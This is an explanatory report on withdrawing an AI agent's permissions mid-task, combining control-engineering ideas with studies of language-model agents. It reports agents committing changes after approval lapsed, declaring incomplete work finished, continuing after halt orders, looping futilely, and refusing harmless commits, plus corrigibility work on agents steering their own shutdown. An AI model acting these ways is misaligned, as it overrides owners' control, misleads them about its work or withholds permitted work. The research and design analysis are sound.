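# Reducing an agent's authority mid-task without causing incoherent behaviour

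## What it means to reduce an agent's authority while it is working

Reducing an agent's authority mid-task means withdrawing some of its permissions while it goes on working with the rest. A company might have a software agent reorganise a database and then decide, halfway through, that the agent may still read the data but no longer change it. This often happens for mundane reasons, such as when an approval lapses, an administrator freezes changes before a holiday, or a monitoring system flags something odd and nobody yet knows whether it matters. The company still wants the work done, so switching the agent off would be an overreaction. But the agent made its plan under the old permissions, and some of its steps will be half done when the permissions change.

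Control engineers, who design systems such as thermostats and autopilots, have long experience of changing a machine's rules while it runs. AI safety researchers have mostly studied stopping an agent completely, and security researchers have recently begun to measure what language-model agents do when they lose an approval mid-task.

### Agents, plans and authority

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, partly on its own initiative, using tools as needed to reach a particular goal. Most of the relevant agents run on a large language model. The model reads a goal in ordinary words, picks a tool (such as a database query or a file editor), reads the result and picks again. Its plan, the sequence of steps it intends to take, is provisional. Zhou and Zhang (2026),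 in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent may find out which resource it needs only after seeing an intermediate result. This makes it difficult to withdraw a permission, since there is no complete plan to check for steps that will now fail.

Authority is the set of actions that an agent is both permitted and able to take, including any limits on their size. An agent can easily lose permission but keep the ability, as when its owner tells it to leave a database alone but it still holds the password. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to that documentation, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and only that program's controls grant or revoke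 access.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the moment when a plan turns into something visible outside the model. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to act rather than only to look things up. But if a call only puts a job in a queue, its effect may come later. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore focuses on the commit, which is "the last point where the system can withhold" the effect.

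An agent can lose a permission between making a call and the commit, when the change takes effect. In Santos-Grueiro's leading example, an agent prepares a software deployment and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. The service deploys anyway, because it checks only whether the file or destination has changed, and neither has. This is an unauthorised effect, meaning a lasting change made without a permission that was valid at the commit. The usual remedy is to check permissions at the commit itself.

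A mode is a set of rules under which a system runs, such as full authority or read-only. The switch is the moment when the old authority ends and the new one begins.

### Three kinds of reduction

An owner can reduce an agent's authority by forbidding an action, tightening a limit on it, or requiring approval for it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes settings that use all three for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In production, the live systems that customers depend on, an agent can read freely, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete at all. A budget also caps the number of changes it can make in a given period. In development, the same agent can make changes without asking and needs approval only to delete. These settings are fixed in advance, and they become a reduction when somebody moves a working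 agent from a looser set to a stricter one, such as from the development settings to the production ones.

When an agent is forbidden to take an action, it can no longer carry out any plan that depends on that action, so it has to find another route or hand the work over. The effects of what it has already done remain. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a small test of this on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The test script registered a tool that doubles a number, called it with 21, wrote the answer 42 into a report file, and then removed the tool. OpenHands carried out 12 of the 13 attempted operations and refused only the call to the missing tool. The report remained after the tool was removed, and the tool worked again once it was re-registered.

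Tightening an agent's rate limit leaves every step of its plan available but can disrupt its schedule. If the agent may now make fifty changes an hour instead of five hundred, it will build up a backlog if it keeps issuing work at the old rate, and it may miss a deadline it would have met comfortably.

Approval puts a person between the agent and the commit. Under *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway suspends the call and shows a reviewer who asked, why, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. A yes covers that one call and expires, so the agent cannot save it up for a different action. The plan may survive intact. But the agent has to wait for an answer it cannot predict, and the data may change while it waits. (If no reviewer is on duty, the requirement amounts to a ban.)

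Agents also learn of a reduction in different ways. In Claude Code, a user can change the rules while the agent works, and the change takes effect from the next tool call. Earlier versions applied it only after the agent finished its turn. If the user denies a whole tool, the model no longer sees it. If the user denies only one pattern of use, the model still sees the tool and can learn of the reduction when a matching call is blocked.

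### What a shutdown does not require

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is the standard formal treatment of stopping an AI system. It defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with attempts to correct it, and studies the simplest correction, a button that makes the agent "stop operating". In the paper's model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts once more. If they have, final actions that count as shutting down score high and all others score low. The model ends after that action, so it has no later step at which the agent could do well or badly.

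Real shutdowns can be more complicated. Soares and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that defining safe shutdown behaviour is itself a hard problem, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that Carey and Everitt later added a requirement that shutting down not cause harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a red button, with a process plant, which operators must shut down in sequence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that legal instruments rarely specify what such a state is.

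So a shutdown can require skill until the agent halts, but none afterwards. An agent with reduced authority has to keep making good decisions with fewer powers, in a situation it partly created using the powers it has lost. Claude Code's handling of a single refusal can lead to either outcome. If the user says no and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working, but a no without a comment in the main conversation ends its turn.

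It also helps to distinguish several facts that people confuse when they think about stopping an agent. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) designed a procedure for certifying that one source of authority can no longer produce effects. They state that the certificate does not establish that the system is idle, that anyone has reversed earlier effects, or that the task is complete. A worker process may rightly keep running because a second owner has independently authorised it, which is normal when authority is reduced.

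### Feedback, memory and modes

A feedback loop measures something, compares the measurement with a target, and acts on the difference. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard control textbook, describes the cycle as sensing, computation and actuation, and gives thermostats and cruise control as everyday examples. The textbook, *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), lists the steps that a computer-based controller repeats: wait for the clock, read the sensor, compute an output, send it, and update the controller state.

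The last of those steps matters most here. Controller state is whatever the controller remembers that affects its next output. A common type of controller computes

u = kₚ·e + kᵢ·∫e dt

where u is the output, e is the current error (target minus measurement), and kₚ and kᵢ are fixed weights. The integral adds up all past error, so it works as a memory. Once the system has settled, the current error is zero, the first term vanishes, and the whole output comes from the memory. In Åström and Murray's model car, holding 20 metres per second on a level road takes a throttle setting of about 0.17, where 1 is fully open. A cruise control of this form, cruising steadily, supplies all of that 0.17 from remembered error. If somebody wipes the memory the throttle closes, although nothing about the road or the speed has changed.

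A hybrid system changes continuously within a mode and jumps between modes. Johansson's example in *Hybrid Control Systems* is a heated room. With the radiator off, the temperature T follows dT/dt = 15 − T and approaches 15 degrees. With it on, T follows dT/dt = 25 − T and approaches 25. A thermostat that turns the radiator on at 18 degrees and off at 20 keeps the temperature moving between those two values. Each jump changes the equation but not the temperature at that moment. In Johansson's contrasting example, a bouncing ball, the jump also changes the velocity. The trigger for a jump can be internal, such as the temperature crossing a threshold, or external, such as an operator turning the radiator off by hand. In *Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Sanfelice (2025) adds a logic variable that records the current mode, and therefore which controller is active.

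Suppose the operator permanently turns off the radiator when the room reaches 20 degrees. By Johansson's equation, the temperature falls below 18 after about half a unit of the model's time and continues towards 15. The thermostat can still measure the temperature and compute that the room needs heat, but it can no longer supply any. An agent that has lost write access to a database is in much the same position. This and later comparisons between control systems and language-model agents are this report's analogies, not Johansson's or Sanfelice's.

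### A migration interrupted at batch six

In a hypothetical case, an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in ten batches of 100. For each batch, it copies the records, checks the copies against the originals, updates a routing list so that applications look up those customers in the new database, and deletes the originals. Both databases and the routing list are in production. During batch six, the agent loses permission to write to production or delete from it. It can still read everything there, write files in its own working folder, and message staff.

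When the switch happens, the agent has copied and checked all of batch six and redirected readers for the first 40 records. It has also queued a job in the old database to delete the originals of those 40 records, but the job has not run yet.

| Records | In the old database | In the new database | Where readers look | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches 1–5 (500) | No | Yes, checked | New | Nothing |
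| Batch 6, first 40 | Yes | Yes, checked | New | Deletion, already in the queue |
| Batch 6, other 60 | Yes | Yes, checked | Old | Redirect, then delete |
| Batches 7–10 (400) | Yes | No | Old | All four steps |

No record is missing, and no customer would notice anything wrong at that instant. The old database holds 500 records and the new one 600, with batch six in both. But when a customer changes address, the application writes the change only to the database it reads that record from. For the 60 records still read from the old database, a change makes the new copy stale and the agent's check of it worthless. For the 40 already redirected, a change makes the original stale, so pointing readers back to the old database would lose the update. The agent also has its own counterpart to controller state: a note that 540 records are redirected, an intention to redirect the 541st, and a belief,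 now false, that it is allowed to.

### Four tests of coherent behaviour

Whether the agent behaves coherently through all this comes down to four tests, which may give different verdicts on the same conduct.

Continuity means that when an agent's authority is reduced, its behaviour changes no more than the new permissions require. An agent that has lost write access has to stop writing, which is a large but correct change. Continuity fails when the agent makes changes that the new permissions do not require, such as starting again from batch one, discarding the check results for batch six, or dropping a read-only audit of the first five batches that it could still finish. The corresponding technique in control engineering is bumpless transfer, which sets the incoming controller's memory so that its output continues from the old controller's.

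The unfinished work also has to end in an acceptable state. For batch six, that could mean serving all 100 records from the new database, or serving all 100 from the old one with any updates carried back. Leaving the batch split is tolerable for a while if a responsible person knows exactly which 40 records are served from one database and which 60 from the other. The agent can't achieve either of the first two outcomes with only read access, so it can fail to leave the work in an acceptable state even if it reasoned well. Whoever withdrew the permission shares the blame, because they chose when to withdraw it and what access to leave.

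Actions the agent takes after the switch must fit its new permissions. The queued deletion breaks this rule if it runs after the switch, even though the agent was allowed to order it at the time. Using another program's password would also break it. A less obvious failure is for the agent to keep retrying the 541st redirect every minute. Each attempt is refused, so nothing unauthorised happens, but the agent is still following a plan it no longer has permission to carry out.

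Finally, the agent should not act to cause the switch or to prevent it. Soares and colleagues apply both bans to their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the ban on preventing a shutdown request but drops the ban on causing one, because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. Similarly, an agent that finds corrupted copies in batch four should report them, even if it will probably lose its write access as a result. The test therefore has to allow honest reporting but rule out steering, such as hiding the corruption to keep the access or inventing some to get out of the job. Utility indifference, a design that makes an agent value being switched and not being switched equally, is meant to remove the motive for both kinds of steering.

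Cases are hard when the tests conflict. An agent that stops immediately at the switch does nothing its permissions forbid, but it leaves batch six split. An agent that learns of the switch a minute ahead and rushes to finish the batch leaves the data in a better state, but it also makes its changes before anyone can stop them. Whether that is tidy work or evasion depends largely on whether the owner gave it the minute to finish the batch.

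## How a badly handled reduction shows itself

The logs of the interrupted migration could show four failures. The queued deletion might run after the agent has lost the right to delete. Batch six might stay split while the agent reports success in its closing message. The agent might spend an hour drafting new ways to redirect record 541, none of which it is allowed to use. Or it might drop everything, including a read-only audit it was still allowed to finish. Researchers have seen versions of all four in language-model agents, mostly on short tasks. Only Santos-Grueiro's experiments withdraw an approval partway through a task and record what the agent does next. The other evidence is less direct, and comes from agents that lost a tool, received a changed request or were told to stop.

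### Acting on a lapsed permission

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service. Three models are commercial (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), and two are open (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). Qwen is by far the smallest of the five. In each task, the agent reads the relevant records, prepares the change and then writes it. Its instructions explicitly allow the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still hold.

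When the agent's first preparation or write returns, either the owner withdraws the approval or a fact that the approval depended on, such as the version of the record, no longer holds. Each model met 36 such changes under each of three conditions. In the silent condition, the agent is not told. In the notice condition, a factual notice arrives with the result of the preparation step. In the status condition, the agent has a tool that would reveal the change, but must decide on its own to use it. A separate checker, which read the services' logs and none of the model's text, decided whether each change was authorised when it was committed.

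The table shows how many runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, completed the task through an unauthorised effect. The last column shows the number of runs in which an agent with the status tool used it after the change.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Checked status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
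| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's denominators differ because Anthropic's interface blocked 107 of Fable's 288 runs across the whole service study, using a cybersecurity filter that also catches harmless security work. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's figures come from a skewed subset.

The silent column is a little unfair to the agents. In 22 of the 36 runs, the change was to the approval itself or to the run's right to continue, which the agent could not have detected with any of its tools, so any agent that finished the job would count as unauthorised. The remaining 14 runs are more telling, because the agent could have found the change with the tools it had for reading and waiting. GPT still finished without authority in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13, having read the facts once and not checked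 them again. Fable did the same in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

A status tool helped mainly GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and whose unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet checked in 12 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22. Qwen never checked. An owner who publishes the current permissions and expects agents to consult them is therefore relying on something only one of these five models did regularly.

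In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions after a notice, the notice arrived too late to affect the write. Qwen had sent the write in the same step as the preparation, and the notice came back with the preparation's result. To separate lateness from disobedience, Santos-Grueiro compared matched pairs of silent and notice runs under a rule fixed in advance. The runs in each pair had the same task, the same change and identical behaviour up to the change, and the notice arrived before any write reached the service. Qwen's unauthorised completions fell from 14 of 22 in the silent runs to 3 of 22 in the notice runs, and Gemma's fell from 32 of 32 to 8 of 32. Those of GPT, Sonnet and Fable fell to zero. Gemma therefore went ahead despite a timely notice more often than Qwen did.

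An agent that sends several actions at once can exceed its permissions even when nobody withdraws any. In a test on LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, all five models put two changes to the same ticket in one message. A person had approved both changes at version 7 of the ticket. The first change created a new version, which voided the approval for the second, but LangChain's standard setup carried out the second anyway. If a reduction in authority arrives partway through a batch, the remaining actions will likewise run without valid permission.

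### Good scores that hide the failure

Most tests of agents measure only whether the job got done, and an agent can usually finish the job after its permission has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro showed this on three original tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated retail customer: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. The experiment added a rule that the customer's account permission could be revoked, then revoked it immediately before the agent's first change. GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs. The official scorer gave every run full credit because it compares only the final state of the database, which matched the customer's request. Since the revocation came too late for any agent to see, the result shows a flaw in the scorer more than in the agents. When a status check did show the revocation,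 every model that ran the check refrained from making the change.

The same thing happened with real code when agents on the OpenHands platform edited, tested and published fixes for two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library. The release service silently withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. In one version, the service checked only that the repository was in the expected state. GPT, Sonnet and Fable published to production in all 12 of their runs, and all the published code passed its tests, so the test results did not reveal that permission had been withdrawn.

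### Work left half done

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention, meaning that the agent declines the task after doing the part it can't undo.

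An agent could avoid this mistake by looking for a seat before cancelling. But if its authority were reduced between cancelling and booking, the seat would still be available and the agent would no longer have permission to book it.

An agent can also leave work half done by declaring it finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from checkpoints where a task was incomplete but still recoverable. With an ordinary controller, the agents ended the task early, without evidence that it was complete, in 40 of 66 runs. With a controller that accepted an ending only if evidence supported it, they did so in none of 66. The tasks and tools were synthetic, and blocking a false finish does not by itself get the work done. Still, the results suggest a risk just after an agent's authority is reduced, when it has an incomplete task and a ready excuse to stop.

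An agent should stop only when no permitted way forward remains. Santos-Grueiro also ran the service tasks on a version of the services that refused unauthorised writes. Of 108 changes, 66 left no authorised route, so the right response was to stop. The other 42 could be put right, for instance by renewing an out-of-date fact or completing a missing prerequisite. GPT recovered and finished 30 of these, Gemma 27, Sonnet 16 and Qwen 9. Fable finished all 29 cases that its provider answered. An agent can avoid unauthorised changes by giving up, so Sonnet's record of making none after a notice is less impressive given the 26 tasks it left unfinished here.

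Agents did much better when their instructions gave them a fallback. In the OpenHands experiment, the release instructions said to publish to staging, a trial environment with its own separate approval, if the agent lost permission for production. When permission was revoked silently and the service checked the approval, it refused the attempt to publish to production. GPT, Sonnet and Fable then published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the twelfth. When they could see the revocation, they used staging in all 12. No agent checked its status before first trying to publish, so under silent revocation they learned of the reduction only when the service refused them.

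Because the instructions named the fallback that agents followed in these runs, the runs don't show that an agent would find one unaided. Gemma and Qwen add little evidence, because they published in only 2 of 32 runs and often hit the step limit, even when nobody had withdrawn anything.

### Replanning to no purpose

Some replanning is necessary when part of a plan becomes unusable, but the agent fails if it keeps putting in effort after this has stopped helping. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks on sites such as an online shop, a map and a code repository. They first ran each task from a request that was incomplete, mistaken or over-specified. They then replayed the run to 60% of its length and inserted a user message that added a missing detail, corrected an error or dropped a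 requirement. The agent kept its progress and continued from the same web page.

The agents that adapted did so quickly, and very few further tasks succeeded between the tenth and thirtieth actions after the message. When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Three open-weight models ended at between 23% and 30%.

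Zou and colleagues also compared each interrupted run with a run on the same task that never received the message. When both runs failed, the interrupted one used an average of 2,624 more tokens (the word fragments in which models write) for Haiku, 1,128 for Sonnet and 351 for Opus. It took only half an action to two and a half actions more, so the extra tokens went mostly into deliberation. When both runs succeeded, Sonnet used about 900 fewer tokens in the interrupted run.

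For each model, between one and five tasks succeeded without the added detail but failed when an interruption introduced it. In Sonnet's four such cases, the interrupted run took almost 22 more actions on average.

I don't think these costs cleanly measure wasted replanning. The comparison run often failed because it lacked the information in the message, so its failure doesn't show that the agent couldn't do the task. More importantly, InterruptBench changes what the user wants, not what the agent is permitted to do. Each message gives the agent something it needs, whereas a reduction takes something away. In a separate test, Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one interruption to 42% with three. Newer models have also superseded the ones InterruptBench tested, including those in Santos-Grueiro's study, and they may adapt better.

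*When Tools Fail* (2026) comes closer to a reduction. Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools, and in one setting they made a tool permanently unavailable. The error messages included "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Tool Permanently Removed", which are similar to what an agent might see after losing a permission. However, the tool failed the first time the agent used it, so the agent never lost a tool that had been working.

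Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55% of tasks when another tool could do the job of the one that was gone. When no other tool could, success meant stopping and reporting the failure, which Sonnet did on 6% of tasks and no model did on more than 9%. In one example, the failing agent lost a tool and went on to call later tools in the chain that depended on it.

Part of the cause was the prompt, which told agents that they must complete every sub-task and gave them no instructions for a dead end. A second prompt warned that tools might fail and told agents to stop and report any step that no available tool could perform. With that warning, Sonnet rose from 6% to 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 9% to 60%. Adding a sentence or two about what to do at a dead end is an easy precaution, although most models still failed in most cases.

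Zhu and colleagues also report agents caught in futile loops of trial and error. Their cost measure gives every failed run the maximum penalty, however long it lasted, so a long, pointless search scores the same as giving up quickly. Larger models may not fix the problem soon. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success, but only about 5 in recovery from failures.

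### Stopping harmless work

The opposite failure is an agent that treats any sign of change as a reason to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 54 synthetic tasks. At the last moment, the agent saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort without checking anything again. When the result flagged a problem, Sonnet and Gemma never committed, GPT committed in 4 of 215 runs, and Qwen committed in 207 of 215.

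GPT aborted all 54 clean cases, which carried no flag, and said that it needed to revalidate first. Sonnet went ahead in only 22 and Gemma in 25. Fable went ahead in 26 of the 33 that its provider answered. Qwen committed all 54, but it committed nearly every case overall.

Yet GPT completed all 72 of its clean runs in the service study, where it could read the records again before writing. The most likely explanation is that it holds back when it cannot check. The option's name, "safe_commit", may also have made it more cautious. If the first explanation is right, an owner who withdraws an agent's read access along with its write access could halt harmless work, because the agent can no longer confirm that anything is still allowed.

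Because caution and recklessness trade off, a test that measures only one of them is easy to pass. Liu and colleagues therefore built their tasks in pairs that differ in a single detail, where the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent gets credit only if it is right on both, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

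Agents seem able to tell a mild instruction from a strict one. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had a server show arriving agents a notice telling them to leave, to slow down, or to take note and proceed. Four commercial models left in 66 of 80 runs when told to leave. None of the five models tested left in any of the 176 runs with a milder notice.

The order to slow down had no measurable effect, which matters for any reduction that tightens a rate limit. But the test was weak because the agents were asked only to check the free space on a disk. That often took a single command, so there was little to slow down.

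### How far notice reaches

The service study makes a good case for telling an agent that its authority has been reduced. But it tested only one kind of notice, which arrived just before the action it concerned, and the agents' instructions already explained how to respond. Results are worse without these advantages.

In another experiment, Munirathinam asked agents to run a routine health check on a server and, after the first or second command, sent them an order to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received the same wording either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation. They acknowledged the order in 0 of 20 runs when it was in the output and in 20 of 20 when it was a message, but they stopped in none of the 40. When they acknowledged it, they typically finished the remaining commands and wrote the summary before mentioning that somebody had asked them to halt.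 Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the command output.

These models are old and were ordered to stop completely, so I would not apply the numbers to a reduction today. The gap between acknowledging a change and acting on it is likely to persist. In one failed InterruptBench run, a user asked for walking and driving times to a university, then named a new starting point. Zou and colleagues describe how an agent may acknowledge such a message yet leave the old starting point in the web form and report times from there. An agent that has lost write access could similarly tell its owner that it understands while a script it launched earlier keeps writing.

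None of these experiments shows what happens on long tasks. The agents in the service study could make at most 16 requests to the model, and the owner made only one change. The study can't show whether an agent would still respect a notice fifty steps later, or work out which of its later steps relied on the lost permission. InterruptBench offers a hint, because it varied when the user's message arrived. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through, and on 57% when it came at 80%. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger models can repair work already under way, while weaker ones struggle to. The evidence for weaker models is shaky, however, because the paper's table prints identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, on every website, so at least one set must be a copying error.

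Agents that run for weeks have a further problem because they also rely on stored notes. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent's memory system retrieves it more readily. A note that says "approved for production" could override a later notice of withdrawal in the same way, even if the agent obeyed the notice on the day it arrived.

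## Choosing the moment and leaving enough authority to finish safely

Before withdrawing a permission, an owner needs to know whether, from where it is now, the agent could still avoid harm with only its remaining authority. If it could, the owner can withdraw the permission at once. If not, even timely and clear notice won't help, because an agent that obeys perfectly will have no way to avoid harm. The owner then has to wait, leave the agent more authority, or accept some damage. Control engineers have methods for checking whether a physical machine can still avoid harm, and a braking car illustrates the main idea.

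### A car that loses some of its braking

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 60 metres from an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s every second (5 m/s²). Someone wants to limit the braking to 3 m/s², perhaps because the brakes are overheating. Can the limit safely take effect now?

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. If the obstacle is d metres away, the car stops in time when v²/2a ≤ d, or

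v² ≤ 2ad

The car has 60 metres in which to stop. It needs 40 metres with full braking and 66.7 metres with the limit. If the limit takes effect now, the car will hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), even if it immediately brakes as hard as the limit allows.

A short delay solves the problem. After x metres of full braking, v² has fallen to 400 − 10x and the remaining distance is 60 − x. The limit is safe once

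400 − 10x ≤ 2 · 3 · (60 − x)

which gives x ≥ 10. At that point the car is doing about 17.3 m/s and is 50 metres from the obstacle. It has lost 2.7 m/s at a rate of 5 m/s², which takes about 0.54 seconds. From there it can stop at 3 m/s² with nothing to spare, so a prudent owner would wait slightly longer.

The delay works only because the car brakes hard throughout. If it coasts for the first half second, it uses up 10 metres and then needs 25 metres of full braking before the limit is safe. If it coasts for a whole second, it needs full braking all the way to the obstacle. An agent that gets extra time before a cut should likewise use it to reach a situation it can handle with its reduced permissions, and leave the rest of its original task alone.

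### Safe sets

The combinations of speed and distance that satisfy v² ≤ 2ad form a safe set, meaning the situations from which a given authority is enough to avoid harm from then on. Control theorists formalise this idea as a controlled invariant set. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) defines this as a set where, from any starting point inside it, some permitted sequence of control inputs keeps the system inside.

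In their example, a vehicle must stay between two walls. It starts between them and immediately brakes as hard as it can, but it still crosses one because it started too fast. The collision-free space therefore isn't a safe set by itself. Lin and colleagues fix this by accounting for speed, using the same v²/2a term as in the car example.

The largest safe set is the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as all the states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. A system can be outside the kernel before it has failed. In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), a toy spaceship can avoid failure indefinitely from states 1, 2 and 3. In state 4 it has not failed yet, but every available action eventually leads to failure, so anyone who checks only for present damage will miss the danger.

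A reduction can move an agent from a state like 3 to a state like 4 even if nothing else changes, because the safe set depends on the agent's authority. Lin and colleagues measure this dependence with the "invariance authority demand", the smallest fraction of full control that can keep the system inside a given set, calculated at the most demanding point on the set's edge. An owner can reduce control to that fraction and the set remains safe.

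Johansson's heated room is an easy case. At 18 degrees, the room cools by 3 degrees per unit of time without heating, and the radiator at full power adds 10, so 30% power is enough to hold it there. If the radiator can run at part power, the owner can limit it to 30% and still keep a room that starts at 18 degrees or more from falling below 18. Turning the radiator off for good is unsafe at any moment, because the room always ends up below 18 degrees.

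The car needs a steady deceleration of 3.33 m/s² to stop within 60 metres, which is 67% of full braking, but the proposed limit leaves only 60%. When the authority is too small for the set, Lin and colleagues suggest either providing more authority or keeping the system within a smaller set. Similarly, the owner of an agent can either leave it more permissions or first bring it into a situation that needs fewer.

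Knowing which actions still work isn't enough to ensure that the agent can finish safely. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (El-Kebir, Berlin and colleagues, 2023) studies machines whose actuators have worn out or jammed, and identifies which of the original commands the machine can still reproduce. Its method can also infer the loss from the machine's behaviour when nobody has reported it. But the car hits the obstacle even though it can still reproduce every braking command up to 3 m/s².

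### How tighter limits can strand a good plan

In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up. A language-model agent that replans after each tool result works in a loosely similar way. The controller can reach a point where no plan satisfies all its limits. Engineers call a controller recursively feasible if having a workable plan at the start guarantees one at every later step.

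The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) gives the usual way to guarantee this, which is to require every plan to end inside a controlled invariant set. At the next step, the controller can reuse the old plan by dropping the action it has just taken and adding one at the end that stays inside the set. There may be a better plan, but the controller has at least this one. For the car, each plan could end with the car at rest before the obstacle, and the added action would be to stay there.

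This argument fails if someone tightens the limits in the meantime, because the old plan may no longer be permitted. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues, 2020) presents controllers for robots and vehicles that discover some constraints only as they move, such as the path of another vehicle. The guarantee depends on the explicit assumption that new information never makes the constraints on an existing plan stricter. A controller can satisfy this assumption by overestimating where the other vehicle might go, so that later observations can only free up space.

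A reduction of authority breaks that assumption. Suppose the car plans to coast for 20 metres and then brake at 5 m/s² for the remaining 40. This plan is feasible and stops the car. Once the limit falls to 3 m/s², the plan is forbidden and no other plan stops the car in time.

An owner who expects to reduce an agent's authority can use Batkovic and colleagues' remedy and have the agent plan for the stricter limits from the start. Zhou and Zhang treat ordinary planning under limited authority as a search for a plan that needs only the permissions currently granted. A natural extension is to require a second plan at each step, one that reaches an acceptable ending using only permissions the owner does not expect to withdraw. The agent can then use its wider authority freely, as long as it never takes a step that leaves it without such a plan.

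It is hard to know which endings are safe. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that controlled invariant sets are extremely hard to compute for systems with nonlinear dynamics or constraints, and that without such a set the controller can be left with no feasible plan. Nobody can write down equations for a company's databases and customers, so the owner of a software agent will usually have to rely on a short list of situations that people have already checked.

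### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is an established way to use a powerful controller that nobody can fully verify. It pairs that controller with a simple, trusted one, which takes over before the situation gets beyond what it can handle. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. Sha's rule is that an aircraft flying under its normal controller should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

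*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, gives the decision rule. A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. At regular intervals, a decision module works out every state that the powerful controller's current command could produce before the next check. The powerful controller stays in charge only if the system would remain safe throughout the interval and be recoverable at the end of it. Since the system starts in a recoverable state, and each interval under the powerful controller ends in a recoverable state, the simple controller always takes over in a state it can handle.

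One of their examples is a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 11. The simple controller can recover from any level between about 0.04 and 10.97. Suppose the powerful controller is raising the level by 2 per unit of time, and the module checks every 0.5 units of time. The level can rise by 1 between checks, so the module has to hand over to the simple controller once the level passes 9.97. At 10.5 the tank has not overflowed, but it would before the next check if the powerful controller kept filling it. If the module checked twice as often, it could wait until 10.47.

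In Simplex, the state of the machine determines when the handover happens. But an owner may withdraw an agent's permission for reasons unrelated to its work, such as an expired approval, and the agent could be at any point in its plan. If the agent follows Sha's rule for the 777 and, while it has full authority, always stays inside the safe set of the reduced authority, the owner can safely reduce its authority at any moment. Following this rule sacrifices some performance. A car that does so has to start braking 66.7 metres from the obstacle, when 40 would have been enough.

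For the record migration, the equivalent would be to redirect all 100 customers in a batch with a single database operation that either completes or changes nothing. If the routing list supports this, the owner can interrupt the agent at any time without splitting batch six.

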